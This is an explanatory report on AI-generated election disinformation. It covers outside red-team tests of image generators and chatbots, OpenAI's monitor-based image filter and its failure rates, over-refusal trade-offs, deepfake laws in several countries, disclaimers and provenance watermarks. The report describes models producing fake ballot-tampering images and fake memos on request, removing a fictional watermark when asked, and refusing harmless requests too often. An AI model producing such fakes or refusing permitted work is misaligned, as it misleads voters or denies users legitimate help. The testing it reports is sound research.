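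AI companies and their critics also disagree about when to check for persuasion risks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before release and chose to handle it through its terms of use. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception "strikes me as a mistake". A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the decision reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before people use a model. The small and variable effects in persuasion experiments suggest that he is right about how hard it is to evaluate, but a company that relies on its terms of use has to enforce them.

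### What testers got when they asked

In early 2024, campaign material was easy to get from ChatGPT despite the rules. The Mozilla Foundation needed about five minutes and an ordinary subscription to get personalised campaign ads for the US election. Jain's experiment suggests that single flyers remained easy to get. ChatGPT made half of the campaign flyers in that experiment, although the candidates were imaginary.

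False images were easy to get as well. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave 40 prompts to each of four image tools for its report *Fake Image Factories* and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney did worst, at 65%, which leaves an average of about 33% for the other three. The center reports that all four tools were vulnerable to prompts about voting, but only some to prompts about candidates. We would expect this if companies had blocked candidates' names, because a prompt for a picture of ballots in a rubbish bin doesn't need to name anyone.

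The table shows this test beside later ones. The rates are not directly comparable, because the testers used different prompts and counted different things.

| Test | Tool | False or violating output |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | Four image tools | 41% |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | Grok | 80% |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | Midjourney | 45% |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | DALL·E | 10% |
| NewsGuard, February 2026 | ChatGPT Voice | 45% |
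| NewsGuard, February 2026 | Gemini Live | 50% |
| NewsGuard, February 2026 | Alexa+ | 0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | 0.35% to 0.71% |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | OpenAI's new image generator | 80% |

For its 2024 comparison, NewsGuard turned 20 false news stories into prompts, and DALL·E illustrated only two of them. By October 2026, OpenAI's generator produced images relaying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). The obvious explanation is OpenAI's decision to allow public figures, though that decision will affect a test about candidates more than one about the news in general. Google's Nano Banana Pro is similarly permissive. NewsGuard found that it put no comparable limits on public figures and also produced a fake CNN broadcast about vaccines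 and autism.

The most useful tests for the midterms come from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, because its researchers repeated them. Between February and August 2026, every tool they tried produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In October they ran the image prompts again. Meta AI now made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text, and Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of six companies had really improved.

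That company was OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. This is compatible with NewsGuard's 80% because NewsGuard asked about candidates, while OpenAI's new rule covers voting. In 2024, the tools were weaker on voting than on candidates, but OpenAI may now be weaker on candidates.

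### Why OpenAI's own figures are so low

OpenAI staff wrote prompts designed to make GPT Image 2.5 produce political images that break the company's rules. OpenAI reports that the system showed users such an image for fewer than 1% of these prompts. A language model first checks the request. A second model, the monitor, then checks the text and any uploaded images, and finally the finished image. The table gives the results for political prompts.

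| Result of the prompt | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating image shown | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Blocked | 9.6% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Harmless image | 89.4% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 282 prompts that produced one violating image for Sunburst, two for Flare and three for the older model. The apparent improvement is therefore a difference of one or two images. With one failure in 282, the true rate for such prompts could easily be as high as 2%.

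That is still far below 80%, probably mainly because the two organisations defined failure differently. OpenAI's automated checker counted images that violated OpenAI's policy, whereas NewsGuard counted images that relayed a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate at an embarrassing event that never happened clearly meets NewsGuard's definition, but whether the checker counted it depends on how OpenAI wrote the checker's instructions. OpenAI may also have counted some of these pictures in a different category, because it puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other", where Sunburst failed for 1.64% of prompts. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users ask for such pictures.

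Nine in ten prompts meant to produce a forbidden political image produced a picture that the checker classified as harmless. For sexual content, only one in ten did, and the system blocked nearly all the rest. This suggests that either OpenAI's political safeguards work mostly by producing a different picture, or the checker accepts most of what the prompts produce, but the published figures don't show which.

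Ahmed saw other tools change pictures in this way. When the Brennan Center's researchers asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail. Ahmed objects that such substitutions are easy to undo and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. Users also benefit from knowing that a model has declined something, because they can then appeal or rephrase an innocent request. Determined people can get around any of these filters.

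Even versions of the same product sometimes applied the rules differently. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the watermark. The fast version removed it on request. By October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the fast version drew a cartoon of it.

### Models that reject a claim and then illustrate it

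The Brennan Center's researchers also gave six chatbots false election claims in writing, using the biographies and posts of real election deniers. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries in search engines deserved more caution.

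The contrast likely arises because answering a question about bribery means judging whether something is true, while drawing a bribed official means making something. Image generators have to be able to draw things that never happened, for example to illustrate a novel. The voice tests in the table support this explanation. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report in *Risky AI* that ChatGPT and Gemini read out false claims in a radio style about half the time when testers told them to. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time, which they attribute to its access to accurate news. Checking requests against the news before drawing them might help image generators too, particularly with polling dates.

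Academic audits have looked mainly at text. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against the companies' own written rules, using another model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. For both scores, the judge came from the same company as the model it tested and may share that model's blind spots. Both tested models are now old.

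OpenAI's usage policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. A broad reading would cover much of the outside testing that NewsGuard and the Brennan Center do. OpenAI may never enforce the rule against them, but auditors who depend on the company's tolerance have some reason to soften their criticism.

### Refusing too much, or unevenly

These audits mostly check whether harmful pictures get through, so a company could score perfectly by refusing every picture of a politician. OpenAI's system card doesn't measure such over-refusal, because every prompt in the evaluation was meant to produce a violation. The 2025 paper OVERT tested image generators with 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but are not, and reported that over-refusal was widespread.

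An invented example shows why small error rates matter. Suppose that 4 million of the 4 billion images people request each week are harmless pictures of politicians, and that the filter wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 80,000. Another 40,000 requests are for deceptive pictures, of which the filter misses 5%, or 2,000. The company then tightens the filter, which halves the misses and doubles the wrongful refusals:

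deceptive pictures prevented = 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000

extra harmless pictures refused = 160,000 − 80,000 = 80,000

Refusals block 80 harmless pictures for every deceptive one. That may be worth it in the last days before an election, when there is no time to correct a fake, but may be hard to justify in the middle of the following year. Providing a cartoon instead of a realistic picture inconveniences the user less than a refusal, though a trainer who wants realistic pictures of ballot tampering for a poll worker course still doesn't get them.

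There is little evidence on whether image generators refuse requests about one party's politicians more often than the other's. The overall rates pool all the candidates, so they can't show a difference between parties. OpenAI's political bias evaluation tests how its models respond to political topics, not whether they will draw an unflattering picture of a senator from either party. A direct test would use requests that differ only in the politician's name, and it would need to be larger than most of these audits. If a generator complied with 16 of 20 requests about one party and 12 of 20 about the other, the gap could easily be chance. With 200 requests for each party, the same percentage gap would be convincing.

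Blocking requests about all politicians equally is one way to avoid favouring a party, and Google tried something like it when it restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024. But equal treatment is hard to achieve with images. A filter that works from a list of names will protect a president better than a mayor, and the list may omit the prime ministers of small countries.

Language could matter in the same way, because a filter has to interpret the request and companies have more English examples to train it on than Hungarian or Bengali ones. It might miss an insult that any local would recognise, or refuse a harmless joke because it contains a word that sounds threatening in translation. Models had similar trouble with Ukrainian memes, where the cultural references were a bigger obstacle than the language. An audit that translated its prompts from English would miss many of these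 errors, since the most effective local fakes probably use local stories.

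## What do laws and labels add?

AI companies' rules bind only the people who use their tools. A law can apply to anyone who publishes a picture, including someone who made it with a downloaded model. But in the United States, courts have struck down or blocked several state laws against AI fakes in campaigns, and the most common kind of law only requires a label. Viewers can learn from a label where an image came from, but labels do less to undo the impression the image leaves, and many viewers don't notice them.

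### More than 30 states, no federal rule

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertising. The Federal Election Commission declined to write one in September 2024. It noted that an older law already forbids campaigns from fraudulently posing as another candidate, with or without AI. An attack ad that names its real sponsor probably doesn't break that law, even if it shows a lifelike fake of the opponent.

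By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws that apply to AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most commonly, these laws require a disclaimer. In Michigan, a deceptive AI video must carry a notice that it has been "manipulated by technical means" and shows something that did not happen. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the law had been used only once by July, by a state Senate candidate who sued over a false portrayal. One of the law's sponsors credits it with keeping Michigan's AI videos to obvious satire, such as a candidate chasing Democrats with a tractor. But obvious satire was common in other places too, so the law may not be the reason.

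Some states prohibit certain fakes outright. Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence an election. The law covers both still images and video if a reasonable person would believe them. Since 2024, state and local candidates who break it also forfeit their nomination or office.

Many bans apply only for a limited time before an election. In Texas the period is 30 days, and a violation is a Class A misdemeanor, Tuquero reports. Citizens for Sanity released its ads about James Talarico in June, almost five months before the election, so the ban did not apply. The Texas law, which dates from 2019, also covers only videos, not still images.

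A short window before an election restricts less speech, but a researcher told Tuquero that much of the damage will already have happened by the time it opens. The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiment with a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, most of the effect faded within a week, which suggests the last days matter most. But a false impression that a campaign repeats all summer might last longer.

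States also differ on who can enforce these laws. Most let the depicted candidate sue, while Maryland leaves enforcement to the state. Virginia gives people a right to their own likeness, which a candidate can defend in court much like a trademark.

### Why bans are hard to defend

California tried to go further with two laws in September 2024. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block deceptive election material. AB 2839 applied to the people who published it, from 120 days before an election until, in some cases, 60 days after, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued on the day the governor signed the laws. He had published a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire".

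Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that he held AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers.

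The ruling on AB 2839, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, shows why such bans are hard to defend. The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one. Because it treated speech differently according to its subject and viewpoint, the judge applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling reason to restrict speech and to choose the least restrictive way of doing it.

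Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason, and mentioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But he found that California had less restrictive options. Candidates could already sue for defamation. The state could have banned only lies about when, where and how to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue. AB 2839 instead allowed anyone who received a deceptive picture to sue, even over a repost.

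The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies, so California could not defend its law, AB 2839, just by showing that the pictures were false. Fraud and defamation are exceptions, but they generally require actual harm, whereas AB 2839 covered material that was only likely to cause harm.

Mendez also suggested that fact-checks and other replies might work instead of a ban. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter them, and even a specific warning did not fully undo the effect of the fake confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment.

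Labelling rules are also hard to apply to satire. AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which in many cases would have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". But if unlabelled satire were exempt, anyone who made a fake could later call it a joke, and realistic satire does fool people. In a related case, there was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had taken Kohls's video to be realistic.

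In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled on a challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. Kohls had labelled his video "PARODY", so the court held that it was not a deepfake under the statute and that he could not challenge the law. Elon Musk then shared the video without saying that it was a parody, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had voted for the law, shared Musk's post. She could sue because her post arguably broke the law. But she had waited more than 16 months, so the court refused to block the law while her case continued.

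Minnesota's law has therefore survived so far without a ruling on whether it violates free speech. X, Musk's company, is challenging the law separately. In September 2026 the state asked a judge to dismiss that case too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The most relevant ruling for still images came from Montana that month. A political committee had altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, for example by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Three candidates complained under a law that *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) describes as prohibiting the use of AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. A flag does not state a position, so an official would have had to decide what it implied and whether that was false. The judge found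 that the law probably violated the First Amendment, but she protected only the committee and its treasurer, so other campaigns still had to obey it in November.

A ban on fake notices with the wrong polling date would probably have the best chance in court. Courts are also more likely to accept bans on AI-made intimate images than bans on political speech, according to a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). Neither kind of ban would cover the ad that showed Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border.

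### Labels in Europe, stricter bans in Asia

The European Union's labeling rules cover more than political ads. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to mark the generators' output in a form that software can read. Generators launched since August 2, 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The later deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

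Since August 2, organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also tell viewers that AI made it. The Act's definition of deepfakes covers realistic fake places, objects and events as well as people. Satire and art need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, which avoids part of the problem in California. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, including many meme makers.

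The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, mainly covers who pays for ads and whom they target. An ad must name its sponsor and the election it concerns, and give access to details of its cost and targeting. The required notice is the same for an honest poster and a deepfake. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply.

South Korea and Singapore ban realistic fakes during campaigns. Singapore's law, passed in 2024, covers flattering fakes of candidates as well as damaging ones, so it avoids the one-sidedness that Mendez objected to. American courts might still reject a similar law because it would restrict political speech.

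| Place | When the ban applies | Main penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 days before an election | Misdemeanor |
| Minnesota | 90 days before an election, and some other periods | Criminal penalties, loss of office |
| California (struck down) | 120 days before, sometimes 60 days after | Lawsuits |
| South Korea | 90 days before an election | Up to seven years in prison |
| Singapore | From the start of the election period until polls close | Fines or up to a year in prison |

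Even a strict ban does not stop people from making fakes. South Korea's election commission reported 129 violations in the first three weeks after the country's ban took effect in January 2024. Officials were looking for fakes, but the count doesn't measure how many they missed or how many the ban prevented.

### Advertisements with invented people

American courts give commercial advertising less protection than political speech, so governments have more freedom to regulate it. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-made people who look real but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular. The duty applies only if the advertiser knows the ad contains one. Ads for films and games are exempt if they use the performer in the same way as the film or game does.

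The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a label reduced clicks by 31.5%, as it did in the New York University and Emory University experiments, a $10,000 campaign would lose about $3,150 worth of clicks. Breaking the law once could therefore be cheaper than obeying it, although a well-known brand would also have to consider the publicity.

New York's label discloses that the person in an ad isn't real, but not whether the face cream works. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule deals with part of that problem by banning testimonials from customers who don't exist, whether AI or a copywriter invented them. The rule targets the false claim, however the advertiser made the picture.

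### What the platforms require

Meta and Google had disclosure rules for political ads before most states did. Since January 2024, Meta has required advertisers to say when a political or social issue ad contains a realistic image, video or recording that someone created or altered digitally to show:

- a real person saying or doing something they did not
- a realistic person who doesn't exist
- a realistic event that didn't happen, or altered footage of a real one

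Cropping, colour correction and other minor edits don't count. Google has had a similar rule for election ads since November 2023. Advertisers tick a box, and Google adds the notice itself in some formats. TikTok doesn't accept political ads.

These rules depend largely on advertisers to disclose their own use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project found that more than 70% of known AI ads in the midterms had no disclaimer, though some may not have needed one, for example because they were obviously unrealistic. The rules also apply only to paid ads. Greg Abbott published his AI picture of Talarico as an ordinary post, which is also how memes usually spread. Platforms have separate labels for such posts, but these labels rely on users to disclose AI or on marks that the image may have lost.

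### What disclaimers do to viewers

A 2024 New York University experiment found that a disclaimer can lower viewers' opinion of the candidate whose ad carries it. Scott Brennen and his colleagues showed people ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried Michigan's notice, some carried Florida's and some had none. Michigan's notice uses the word "manipulated" but doesn't mention AI, while Florida's says that generative AI helped to create the video but doesn't suggest that anything in it is false.

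In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen explains that the drop in ratings came mainly from people judging candidates of their own party or of no stated party, perhaps because people already rated the other party's candidates so low. The effects were small, partly because many people overlooked the labels, and up to 37% did not recall seeing one.

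In attack ads, the notice lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change ratings of the target. However, people who saw an attack ad without a notice rated the two candidates about equally, so the attack may have done the target little harm that a notice could undo.

These results give campaigns a reason to avoid AI where a state requires disclosure, and to hide it where enforcement is weak. Requiring labels on all AI ads would also burden harmless uses. A candidate who used AI to generate a sunset behind her own photograph, for example, could lose some trust even though the picture deceived nobody. Even so, viewers in the study preferred labels on all AI ads, or a ban on deceptive ones, to the usual state approach of requiring labels only on deceptive uses.

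Other research suggests that labels don't weaken an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

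The margin of error runs from 1.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher, so the label might have removed up to about a sixth of the effect. 31% of people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message, which makes the two groups more alike. Calling the model an "expert" may have made the label sound like a recommendation. A notice with the word "manipulated" might have had a different effect.

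The two studies are compatible because Brennen's team tested videos and asked about the candidates behind them, while Gallegos and colleagues tested text and asked about policies. A reader can distrust a message's author and still accept its reasons. But a deepfake's whole argument is often the event it appears to show, so learning that the event never happened should matter more.

For still images, the best evidence comes from the commercial ads that lost clicks when researchers labelled them. It shows that people react to a label on a picture, but not whether a label would weaken an implicit claim about a candidate. A similar experiment with campaign flyers could test that.

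### How provenance marks work

A disclaimer depends on the sponsor's honesty, but an image generator can mark its pictures automatically. One method is signed metadata, usually in the C2PA format:

1. The generator writes a record of which program made the picture and that the program used AI.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the picture, a number that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the record.
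3. The company signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. A checking program computes the fingerprint again and verifies the signature with a matching public key.

If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, the record belongs to that picture and nobody has changed either since the company signed it. But the record is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a screenshot loses it. Many websites also remove it when someone uploads a file.

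An invisible watermark is harder to lose. Google's version, SynthID, changes the picture's pixels slightly in a pattern that people can't see but a trained detector can find. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the pattern usually survives. Editing the picture heavily or redrawing it with another generator can destroy the pattern.

Tuquero gives the example of a picture Abbott posted of Talarico as a woman. According to Google's Gemini, Google's AI tools had created or altered most or all of the picture. Gemini can detect SynthID, so it presumably found the watermark.

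This is good evidence that someone used Google's tools on the picture. It doesn't show who made the picture, what they asked for or whether they started from a real photograph. The check also added little for most viewers, who could tell that the picture was not an ordinary photograph of Talarico. It would be far more useful for a believable fake, such as a fake image of a candidate shaking hands with an unpopular colleague.

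If Gemini had found no watermark, that would have shown very little. The picture could have come from another company's generator or from an open-weight model that adds no watermark, or it could have lost its watermark. A watermark can also mislead, because someone could take a real, embarrassing photograph, have Google's tool make a trivial change, and cite the watermark as proof that the whole scene is fake.

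### Do unlabelled fakes look more real?

If people get used to seeing labels on AI images, they may assume that an image without one is authentic. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the rest.

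Those warnings flagged a story as false, whereas an AI label describes only how someone made a picture, so the effect may be weaker for AI images. But the problem could grow as labels become more common. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 political pictures circulate: 900 are authentic, 80 are harmless AI images and 20 are deceptive AI images. Marks survive on 60 of the harmless AI images but on only two of the deceptive ones, because people who want to deceive choose tools that don't add marks, or remove the marks afterwards.

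| | All pictures | Pictures without a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 938 |
| AI-made | 100 (10%) | 38 (4.1%) |
| Deceptive | 20 (2%) | 18 (1.9%) |

A viewer who finds no mark on a picture can reasonably conclude that it is less likely to be AI-made. But it is almost as likely to be deceptive as it was before the viewer checked, because most marked pictures came from people who weren't trying to fool anyone.
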